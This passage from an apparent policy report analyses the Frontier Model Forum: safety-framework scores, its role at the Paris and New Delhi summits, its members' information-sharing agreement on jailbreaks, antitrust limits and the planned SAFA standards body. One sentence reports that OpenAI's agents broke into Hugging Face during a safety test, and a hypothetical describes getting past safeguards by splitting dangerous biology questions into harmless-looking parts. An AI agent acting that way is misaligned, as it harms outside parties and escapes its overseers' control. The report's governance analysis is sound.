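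|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | No | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% |
| Nvidia | No | 16% |
| xAI | No | 16% |
| Magic | No | 11% |
| Naver | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | 8% |

All these scores are low, partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so the companies could do much better by copying one another. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most did not mention a dedicated executive for risk. They often left the important decisions to their own discretion. The Forum was unlikely to change this, since its own brief on components repeatedly uses phrases like "as appropriate" and "to the extent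 feasible".

The study measures what companies wrote, not what they did. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation. The ranking also depends on the method. The study places Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer written commitments, but AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

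### Members and non-members

On average, the Forum's six members scored 24% and the six other companies 14%. Much of this difference has explanations other than the Forum's influence. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers, wrote their first frameworks about a year before the Forum published any guidance on them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the members that started writing frameworks after Seoul, averaged 19%, only five points above the non-members.

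G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, raised the non-members' average considerably. The other non-members averaged 12%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then scored it. G42 may have done well because its advisers knew what a good framework should contain, or because they shared the scorers' idea of one. In either case, G42 outscored four of the six members with help from outside the Forum.

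The Forum also chooses its members partly for their safety work, so they would probably score higher even if its guidance had no effect. Most members are also much larger than Cohere or Magic and can afford more staff to write and carry out a framework.

The scores for each group of criteria also suggest that the Forum's work on thresholds did not make a large difference. If it had, members' lead over non-members should be widest on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Members average 21% there, against 13% for non-members. Their widest lead is on safeguards, where they average 30% and non-members 12%. In May 2025, Anthropic, which scored highest on safeguards, published the version of its framework that the researchers used. The Forum did not publish its report on safeguards until 30 June.

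Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap when they scored 16 companies on the White House promises. They used 30 yes-or-no questions and information the companies had published by the end of 2024. The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. The researchers called this striking and noted that the Forum had published reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. However, the Forum's technical reports on frameworks all came out after the study's cut-off date.

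Membership itself could earn a company a point in that study, because one question was whether it belonged to a body that shares information about risks. That point adds about three percentage points to a score and explains little of the gap. A more serious problem is that the Forum's six members are also six of the seven companies that made the promises first, in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but it had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. The effect of joining the Forum is therefore almost impossible to separate from whatever led these companies to make the promises early.

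A better test would follow the same companies over time. If several members changed their frameworks in the same way soon after a Forum report, and comparable non-members did not, the Forum's influence would be a more likely explanation. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all revised their first frameworks, so their versions can be compared. Even then, the members might have agreed on the change before the report was written, as the case of Meta's thresholds suggests.

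### From voluntary frameworks to law

Two jurisdictions have since given the frameworks legal weight, according to Stelling and colleagues. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. What counts as a violation is still unclear. Vague commitments are presumably harder to violate, so loose wording that was only convenient in 2024 now has a legal advantage.

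The researchers do not mention a role for the Forum in their account of these rules. GovAI's involvement in the EU code is easier to document. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 paper that defined frontier AI as a regulatory category, served as a vice-chair in the drafting while he was GovAI's director of policy and research. That role is a much more direct way to influence a text than publishing an issue brief that officials might not read.

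California's law does not name an industry body either. It uses the term "frontier AI framework", which the Forum had adopted by June 2025, but Meta had already used it as a title in February. The term is also too generic to prove that lawmakers took it from either organization.

The law also requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, a requirement that may matter more to the Forum. The Forum's briefs are an obvious source to cite, since it presents several of them as statements of consensus. California's officials would then have to decide whether agreement among six American companies counts as an industry consensus.

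## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: the Forum at the side events

By February 2025, the Forum had published guidance on AI safety, the subject that had brought governments to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. France and India, the next two hosts, were more interested in investment, access and development. The Forum ran one side event in Paris and spoke at at least three events in New Delhi, all separate from the governments' negotiations.

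| Date | Event | What the Forum did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | "Securing the Future of AI", Paris | Organised it |
| 19 February 2026 | Evening panel on deploying frontier AI securely, New Delhi | Sent a panellist |
| 20 February 2026 | Panel on monitoring AI agents, New Delhi | Its director gave the closing remarks |
| 20 February 2026 | Panel on AI standards, New Delhi | Its director was a panellist |

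### Ninety minutes in Paris

The Forum's event, "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches", took place at the École normale supérieure on the second and last day of the summit. The university's programme, ENS-PSL's *Securing the Future of AI* (2025), lists two short discussions, each moderated by someone from the Forum. The first was to cover how to develop safety frameworks, and the second how the organisations that write global AI standards could begin to agree on the main elements. The Forum had published its brief on thresholds three days before the summit.

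The Forum wrote in the programme that there was "little consensus" on how to structure and carry out such frameworks. Three months earlier, it had described its guide to the frameworks' components as a preliminary consensus among its members. Both statements can be true, because six American companies had agreed on an outline but the wider standards community had not. The Paris event was an attempt to bring the outline to that wider community.

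The Frontier Model Forum's annual report names ten panellists but not their employers. At least three worked for member companies a year later: Amanda Craig at Microsoft, Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind and Esther Tetruashvily at OpenAI. Two others, Chris Painter from METR and Chloé Touzet from SaferAI, came from non-profits that examine the companies' work. SaferAI's researchers later gave every member's framework a low score. The Forum therefore did not choose only sympathetic speakers, but its report mentions no government, standards organisation or international body among the participants, which is a strange gap in a discussion about global standards.

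The Forum called the event "an official public discussion" in the programme and a side event in its annual report, but other groups held events with similar status and subjects. On the same day, the OECD held three official side events on AI governance at its headquarters, organised with SaferAI, a United Nations human rights project and the AI Standards Hub, according to *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* (2025). A day earlier, a Japanese vice-minister and the head of research at Cohere, a Seoul signatory that was not a Forum member, had discussed the companies' commitments on another panel, listed in interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025).

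France also kept AI safety on its official programme. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, Australia's industry department describes a "Trust in AI" track that covered the Seoul commitments, the network of AI safety institutes and the international scientific report on AI safety. So governments were still working on safety frameworks in Paris, but there is no evidence that they gave the Forum a role.

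Nothing connects the Forum's event to the Paris statement. Countries issued the statement on the day of the event, too late for a morning panel to change it. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and several other public bodies whose work the statement acknowledges, but no industry association.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described industry and investors showing off their innovations while everyone else seemed to hold "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". The Forum, although funded by industry, was at the separate summit. Its attendance may still have been useful, since a panel can help the people who write safety frameworks without affecting what heads of government sign. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found that the side events showed a year of progress in research on managing AI risks,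 even as political momentum faded in the main hall.

### Three panels in New Delhi

In New Delhi a year later, the Forum's participation was easier to trace, but the summit coverage mentioned no event of its own. Its best-documented appearance was at a session on AI agents on 20 February 2026. The Partnership on AI, whose head had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, organised the session at the summit's main venue. The Partnership's *Building Momentum* describes it as part of the official proceedings, so "side event" slightly understates its status.

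Partnership on AI's advance notice, *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), listed three sources for the discussion: the organisation's own work on monitoring agents in real time, its upcoming research on AI assurance, and the Forum's work on safety thresholds. AI assurance means measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, preferably with an independent inspector. One planned topic was how threshold-based frameworks could make oversight faster and more credible.

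The panellists then said little about that topic. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), they discuss standards for agents, the cost of testing and the shortage of evaluations in African and Indian languages, but not the Forum's thresholds. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind came closest when he mentioned his company's own safety framework.

Forum staff spoke, and Meserole closed the session by drawing out three themes: assurance methods have to mature as agents spread, the effort has to be global, and every sector shares responsibility for it. He told the audience to download the Partnership on AI's new reports but did not mention any of the Forum's.

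Two of the six company representatives on the Forum's board, Larter and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton, also spoke, both for their employers. Crampton argued that testing after release matters even more for agents than for other systems, because agents can chain actions and adapt over time. Her argument points to a limit of the Forum's threshold work, much of which helps developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An agent may pass that check and then do something unexpected with a customer's email account. Thresholds can still determine which agents need the closest monitoring, but nobody on the panel mentioned this use.

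At the session on standards the same day, Meserole said that good practice in managing frontier risks now needed to "graduate into actual formal standards", according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). He explained that some American states require developers to have a safety framework without specifying what should be in it, and that standards could fill the gap. He also said that an open standards body has a legitimacy that "you don't have if it's just industry or just government". His remark implies that the consensus papers of the Forum, the industry association he heads, lack this legitimacy.

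Craig, Barnhart and Tetruashvily, who had all been on the Forum's panel in Paris, joined him to represent Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The session also included Singapore's government and the Bureau of Indian Standards. The Forum's account of Paris mentions no public bodies of this kind. The session was probably a better chance for the Forum to reach people who write standards than its own event had been.

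The third appearance was at the Imperial Hotel on the evening of 19 February. An unnamed Forum representative joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to discuss how differences between national rules create uncertainty for companies. Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event* (2026), which carries the organisers' account, does not report what the representative said.

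### What the companies promised India

Hours before that panel, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers made the commitments. Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine of them: five Forum members (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta) and four Indian developers (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI).

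There are two commitments, both voluntary. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* gives the fullest account of their terms:

- **Usage data.** Companies will develop better measures of how AI is spreading through the world economy. They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the Geneva summit.
- **Evaluation in more languages.** Companies will improve how they assess AI systems across languages, cultures and local uses.

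Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a set of questions for AI developers that grew out of a G7 agreement. They may share the usage data directly or through international collaborations, according to The Sunday Guardian. The work on languages includes building flexible benchmarks for languages that existing tests neglect. Vaishnaw wanted the usage data to inform policy on jobs and skills, and the language work to make AI perform better in developing countries.

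In Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all. The New Delhi commitments contain nothing comparable and are easier to keep, since a company can meet both of them without ever delaying a release. IAPS called them a retreat from Seoul but added that the Seoul pledge had limited practical effect.

Cyrus Hodes co-founded AI Safety Connect, which helped to organise the evening at the Imperial Hotel. He welcomed the commitments but said they did not address how companies make safety decisions or assess risks before release. In Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said people had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but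 none of it reached the official outcome.

### Who shaped the commitments

The Forum probably had no part in drafting the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Vaishnaw credited the companies, and according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he invited their leaders onto the stage without mentioning the Forum. The companies may have discussed the commitments at a Forum meeting, which would leave no public trace, but other organisations are more likely sources of the content.

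The Partnership on AI has the best documented claim to credit for the first commitment. Its head, Rebecca Finlay, told the session on agents that its 2025 progress report had "directly called for" frontier AI companies to share usage data. The report came before the commitment and matches it, but some companies had already started to share such data, so India may have got the idea from them. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the second commitment to years of research and advocacy by language-technology specialists. India also had its own reasons to ask for this commitment, since it has well over 100 languages and a large domestic market for AI that works in them.

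Neither subject fits the four areas of work listed in the Forum's annual report: biology, cyber attacks and defence, the security of AI systems themselves, and safety frameworks. The Forum's stated mission also includes nuclear and chemical weapons, but neither has its own workstream. A biologist who advises the Forum on tests for dangerous laboratory skills has little to contribute to a survey of chatbot use among Indian shopkeepers.

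The two agendas are closer on languages. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in English but answers the same question in Tamil, its safeguards have failed, and only a test in Tamil would reveal it. Larter told the panel on agents that benchmarks in different languages matter for safety and security as well as for product quality. The Forum does not seem to have offered India a method for testing safeguards against severe misuse in several languages, though doing so would have suited both the host's theme and the Forum's own mandate.

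### A narrow mandate or self-sufficient members

The Forum may have been marginal partly because its mandate did not fit what the hosts wanted to discuss. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, deals with affordable access to AI, economic growth and social good. The Forum works on risks from biological weapons and cyber attacks, so it had little to add on those topics.

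Companies also founded the Partnership on AI, but its remit is much broader than the Forum's. After Paris, it spent a year on AI assurance, a subject that covers both safety and the needs of poorer countries. In New Delhi it released two reports, had a Singaporean minister as a keynote speaker, and could point to a commitment that matched its earlier proposal. It has since promised to track whether companies and governments keep their summit commitments, and to hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. The Forum appeared as a guest on the Partnership's programme. The Partnership's broader mandate evidently helped, although it also has many more kinds of members and years more experience of this sort of work.

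The other possible reason is that the Forum's members did not need it at the summits. India dealt directly with the companies on its commitments. The White House also did so when it convened a New Delhi panel on standards for agents with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards*. Inviting companies individually let the White House include xAI, the only one of the four that doesn't belong to the Forum. Even when the Forum spoke at an event, its members were usually on the same stage and could speak for themselves.

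Neither explanation for the Forum's low profile fully fits Bletchley. The agenda there suited the Forum almost perfectly, yet the Forum had no formal speaking role, so a poor fit with the agenda cannot be the whole reason. It also makes little sense to say that the members *no longer* needed the Forum, because their chief executives had their own invitations to the first summit as well. The Forum was more visible in New Delhi, where the agenda suited it worst, most likely because it had grown. At Bletchley it had one employee and one new paper, and by 2026 it had a staff and a couple of years of publications that organisers could build a panel around.

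On this evidence, the Forum's absence from negotiations owes more to its members' direct access to governments than to its mandate, while its absence from the texts owes more to the mandate. A government that wants a promise from Google will ask Google, whatever the subject. It may consult a specialist body for ideas about what to include in the promise, but France and India had little use for the Forum's speciality.

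Records from the hosts and the Forum could test that judgement:

- Applications for events would show whether the Forum asked for a larger role and the hosts refused, which would point to the mandate, or whether it never asked.
- Drafts of the New Delhi commitments, with the comments on them, would show whether India consulted the Forum and whether anyone proposed a clause on severe risks.
- Minutes of the Forum's board would show whether members told it to leave the summits to them. A company that pressed India on biological risks in its own name while the Forum stayed silent would be strong evidence that it preferred the individual channel.

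Some of this may be obtainable through freedom of information requests. A British request produced the list of organisations that officials invited to the San Francisco conference, and France and India have similar laws. But the Forum's minutes are private, and it has no duty to release them.

The Geneva summit could also help to distinguish between the two explanations. If Switzerland puts severe risks back on the main agenda and asks the Forum for technical advice, the Forum's narrow mandate will look like the main obstacle in Paris and New Delhi. If severe risks return to the agenda and Swiss officials again deal only with the companies, it will be hard to attribute the Forum's place at the side events to the agenda.

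## The 2025 information-sharing agreement and the standards body planned in 2026

Outside the summits, the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets them warn one another about dangerous flaws in their models and about people trying to exploit them. By September 2026, however, three of the Forum's four founders were planning a separate organisation to set safety standards for the industry.

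### Three kinds of information

The founders had promised secure channels for sharing information when they launched the Forum in July 2023, so the agreement took them 20 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent the last year of that time settling the scope and the legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. All six members signed. The agreement is voluntary, so it allows a company to share what it knows but does not oblige it to. It covers three categories:

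| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, which corrupts a model through its training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission | Likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons or cyber attacks; models acting autonomously |

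One incident can involve all three. If a criminal group tricks a model into writing working attack code, the trick is a vulnerability, the group and its methods are a threat, and the model's ability to write the code is a capability of concern.

Rivals want this information because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Publishing the jailbreak would warn them, but attackers would read it too. Six companies would need 15 separate confidentiality agreements to cover every pair, so a single agreement is simpler. A company is also more likely to admit an embarrassing flaw if it expects its competitors to do the same.

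### How a report reaches other members

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the exchange works. The Forum has since published more, mostly in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May. The likely route is as follows:

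1. A member discovers something and checks that it fits one of the three categories.
2. The member sends it through the Forum's private channel, which has legal and technical protections for trade secrets.
3. The teams at other members that work on defences against that risk receive it.
4. They use it only for purposes on an agreed list.

The list has nine purposes, all concerning safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. A company can therefore use a rival's report to repair its own filters, but presumably not to win the rival's customers. The Forum has not said whether its staff read every report, how quickly a member should pass on an urgent one, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

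Before the agreement, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Anyone could already read those publications, so the agreement matters more for information that a company would never publish.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cyber security, meaning requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about a flaw in a hospital's software might come from the hospital's engineer or from someone planning to extort money from the hospital.

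By May, the Frontier Model Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many reports there were or how many members had contributed, and it did not describe any flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. Outsiders therefore cannot yet verify that the exchange has made models safer. Keeping the flaws secret is sensible, but the Forum could publish totals without helping an attacker.

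The exchange also leaves out some companies that need it, such as xAI and Mistral. A jailbreak that works on the members' models may also work on theirs. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but in May it still described this as work in progress.

### What governments receive

Governments do not seem to receive anything directly through the agreement. The founders had wanted a channel for both companies and governments, but in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it could appropriately share with officials. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop that month, the Forum added that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

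The Forum distinguishes between sharing and reporting. Companies share information continuously and voluntarily so that everyone can learn from it, whereas they report a serious incident to an authority after it happens, usually because the law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, since engineers are unlikely to discuss near misses freely if every discussion might lead to a fine. But separating sharing from reporting also suits the companies, because it keeps their most candid information away from regulators.

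Governments mostly hear about these risks from individual companies. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, Meserole (2026) pointed out that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, which he said would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He also asked for clarity on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency.

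### What antitrust law allows

The Forum's members compete for the same customers, so American antitrust law limits what they can tell one another. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They usually judge an exchange of information case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The risk is greatest when companies in a market with few sellers, such as frontier AI, discuss their future plans.

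Felstead identifies four dangers for AI companies that work together on safety: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. He argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop useful cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. Instead, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that December. The Forum's members therefore had less official guidance when they signed their agreement a few months later than when they were negotiating it.

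A hypothetical exchange shows where the difficulty starts. Company A finds that its model will answer dangerous biology questions if a user splits them into harmless-looking parts. It sends the other members the pattern, its test results and a filter that blocks the trick. They test their own models and install similar filters. Each company still decides for itself what to release, when and at what price. This exchange is probably lawful, because it removes a danger without reducing competition. (In 2014, the same two agencies took a similar view of properly designed exchanges about cyber threats.)

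Now suppose Company A adds that its next model has crossed a capability threshold for biology, so it will delay the launch from March to June and then sell the biology features only to business customers at a higher price. It asks the others about their plans, and they reply that they will wait until June too. Customers now wait longer for every company's model, and the companies know one another's launch dates and some of their prices. A court could infer an agreement to restrict output even though nobody signed one.

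Good intentions would not necessarily protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is too dangerous. One form of cooperation Felstead lists for AI companies is a joint pause in development once a model breaches a safety threshold. It might be the most valuable form in an emergency, but it is also among the hardest to reconcile with antitrust law.

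Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive of the Forum's three categories, because a warning that a new model can carry out a certain attack also reveals to rivals how advanced the model is, and perhaps that its launch is near. The Forum could reduce this problem by describing the capability without naming the company or the model.

Distillation is a harder case because companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to cooperate against it. According to *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been using the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies are copying their models. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The copies cost less, so competitors could use them to undercut the three companies. US officials reportedly estimate that Silicon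 Valley's AI developers lose billions of dollars in profit a year to copying.

Meserole told the subcommittee that the industry needed clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". More than a year after signing the agreement, the members were evidently still unsure of its legal limits. Felstead proposes that Congress or the regulators create safe harbours, which are rules that protect specified kinds of cooperation from prosecution.

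### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). The body would test the most powerful models before their release. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading researchers and buy a lot of computing power.

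OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

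李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays the details of The Information's report. SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a company releases a model
- setting rules for how developers disclose safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards
- deciding what qualifications independent auditors need

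The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. SAFA would also decide which models are advanced enough to need an assessment. The group did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though SAFA could add them later if their models became capable enough.

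The companies had originally wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create it. According to 李, the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it publicly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support within the Trump administration. Both accounts may be right, since the executives' objections could have caused this lack of support. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, so SAFA would have no government supervisor.

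When Stan wrote on 28 September, SAFA was still a plan with no published rules or enforcement powers. Candidates for its top posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who had run President Biden's science office. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, which had introduced the idea of safety frameworks. 金融界 wrote that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but 李 wrote that the group had not yet formally contacted some of the people on its list.

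### How the brokerage regulator works

SAFA's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerages. US law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members and examines their records at least once every four years, and more often for riskier firms. It can fine, suspend or expel firms that break the rules, and an expelled firm can no longer deal with the public.

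The penalties can be large. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in compensation after it gave them misleading information and its systems failed during heavy trading.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA itself. In the 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, did too little to stop dealers on the Nasdaq stock market from keeping trading costs artificially high. The SEC censured the association in 1996 and made it strengthen its enforcement. SAFA, as planned, would have no agency above it to correct such a failure.

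Government supervision would also help protect an AI standards body from antitrust claims. Courts have largely shielded securities self-regulators from antitrust claims over rules that the SEC supervises. A private AI body could not count on the same protection if it told competing developers when they could release their models. The companies probably lost this legal advantage when the federal version of their plan failed.

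### The nuclear industry's alternative

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that an industry body can be strict without the power to fine anyone. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team of experts to grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but discloses them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade.

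INPO also benefits from outside pressure. The industry's mutual insurer, which plant owners control, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant down. In the late 1980s, the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and top executives left soon afterwards.

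| Feature | FINRA | INPO | The Forum | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary, but every US plant operator belongs | Voluntary; six companies | Undecided |
| Checks on members | Regular examinations | Expert visits and grades | No inspections | Outside tests and audits; its own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Pressure from peers and higher premiums | No published penalties | Not yet set out |
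| Government's role | SEC supervises it | Separate federal regulator for the plants | No supervisor | No supervisor |

Like INPO, the Forum brings together companies that run a dangerous technology, circulates lessons in confidence and writes guidance on good practice. But it does not inspect or grade its members, and several leading developers do not belong to it. Its board consists mostly of policy staff, who have less power than a chief executive to change how a company builds its models.

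INPO's members had two advantages that AI companies lack. Most nuclear companies sold electricity in their own regions and did not compete for the same customers, so they had less to lose by revealing their mistakes. They also knew after Three Mile Island that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an AI disaster could similarly damage the whole industry's reputation, but that no single company has enough reason to pay to prevent it.

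Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual one, that would cover a few major AI developers against catastrophes. The insurer would have a financial reason to inspect the developers and refuse cover to careless ones. Trout doubts that the companies would create one unless the law required them to. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the idea but did not fund his research. Such an insurer could give SAFA some influence over its members even without the power to fine them, but none of the reported plans includes one.

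### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote on 13 September that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest in this, since strict standards would cost a smaller company relatively more, and Cohere's safety framework had the lowest score in SaferAI's comparison. But his concern has a precedent.

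In the 1970s, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published safety codes for boilers. The vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted them was an executive at a manufacturer, and he helped draft a letter of inquiry aimed at a competitor's safety device. The subcommittee's chairman, who worked for an insurer, wrote a reply implying that the device violated the code, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it against the competitor. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. SAFA's founders could face the same temptation on a larger scale, because they would help decide which of their rivals' models are dangerous enough to need testing.

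Its plan to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round weakens the charge for now, because a cartel trying to burden its competitors would be more likely to start with them. But the founders would still be writing standards that those developers might later have to meet, and 李 reports fears that open-source developers in particular would have little say in them.

Other critics doubt that an industry can police itself. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea, according to Stan. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries about risk by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

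The companies can reply that they asked for federal oversight first and that the White House told them to start without it. OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Hassabis's case for industry money is practical, since few governments can match what the companies pay researchers or spend on computing. These arguments justify starting with a private body, but they are much weaker reasons to keep it private. If Congress legislates, it may copy standards SAFA has already written, which would give the three founders a head start over everyone else.

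### Why the founders did not use the Forum

According to published reports, the companies acted in 2026 because Hassabis made his proposal, the executive order stalled and the White House asked the industry to agree on standards. Public concern was also growing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a safety test. The talks had begun before the alarm of that September. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* found that they started before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

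The reports do not directly explain why the founders wanted a new organisation when they already had one whose mission includes standards, so what follows is inference.

Meta is the most likely obstacle to turning the Forum into a regulator. The Forum usually publishes only what all its members, including Meta, can accept. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea of a standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to give the Forum that role if a member it would regulate objected. A new body let them start with the companies that already agreed.

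The Forum also raised about $3 million in fiscal 2025, far too little to test models at the scale Hassabis had in mind. It could have asked its members for more, so the lack of money was probably a secondary reason.

Credibility may have mattered more. In New Delhi, Meserole had said a standards body lacks legitimacy if only industry runs it. A new organisation with a well-known chief executive and outside scientific advisers might look more independent than a trade association, although the same companies would back it. The candidates came from both a Republican and a Democratic administration, which suggests the group wanted support from both parties.

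Microsoft's absence from the reported list of SAFA's planners is harder to explain, because it helped found the Forum. Microsoft may have objected, or the other three may have started without it. If Microsoft and Amazon join later and Meta stays out, Meta's opposition will look like the main reason for avoiding the Forum. If neither Microsoft nor Amazon joins, the split among the Forum's members is probably wider.

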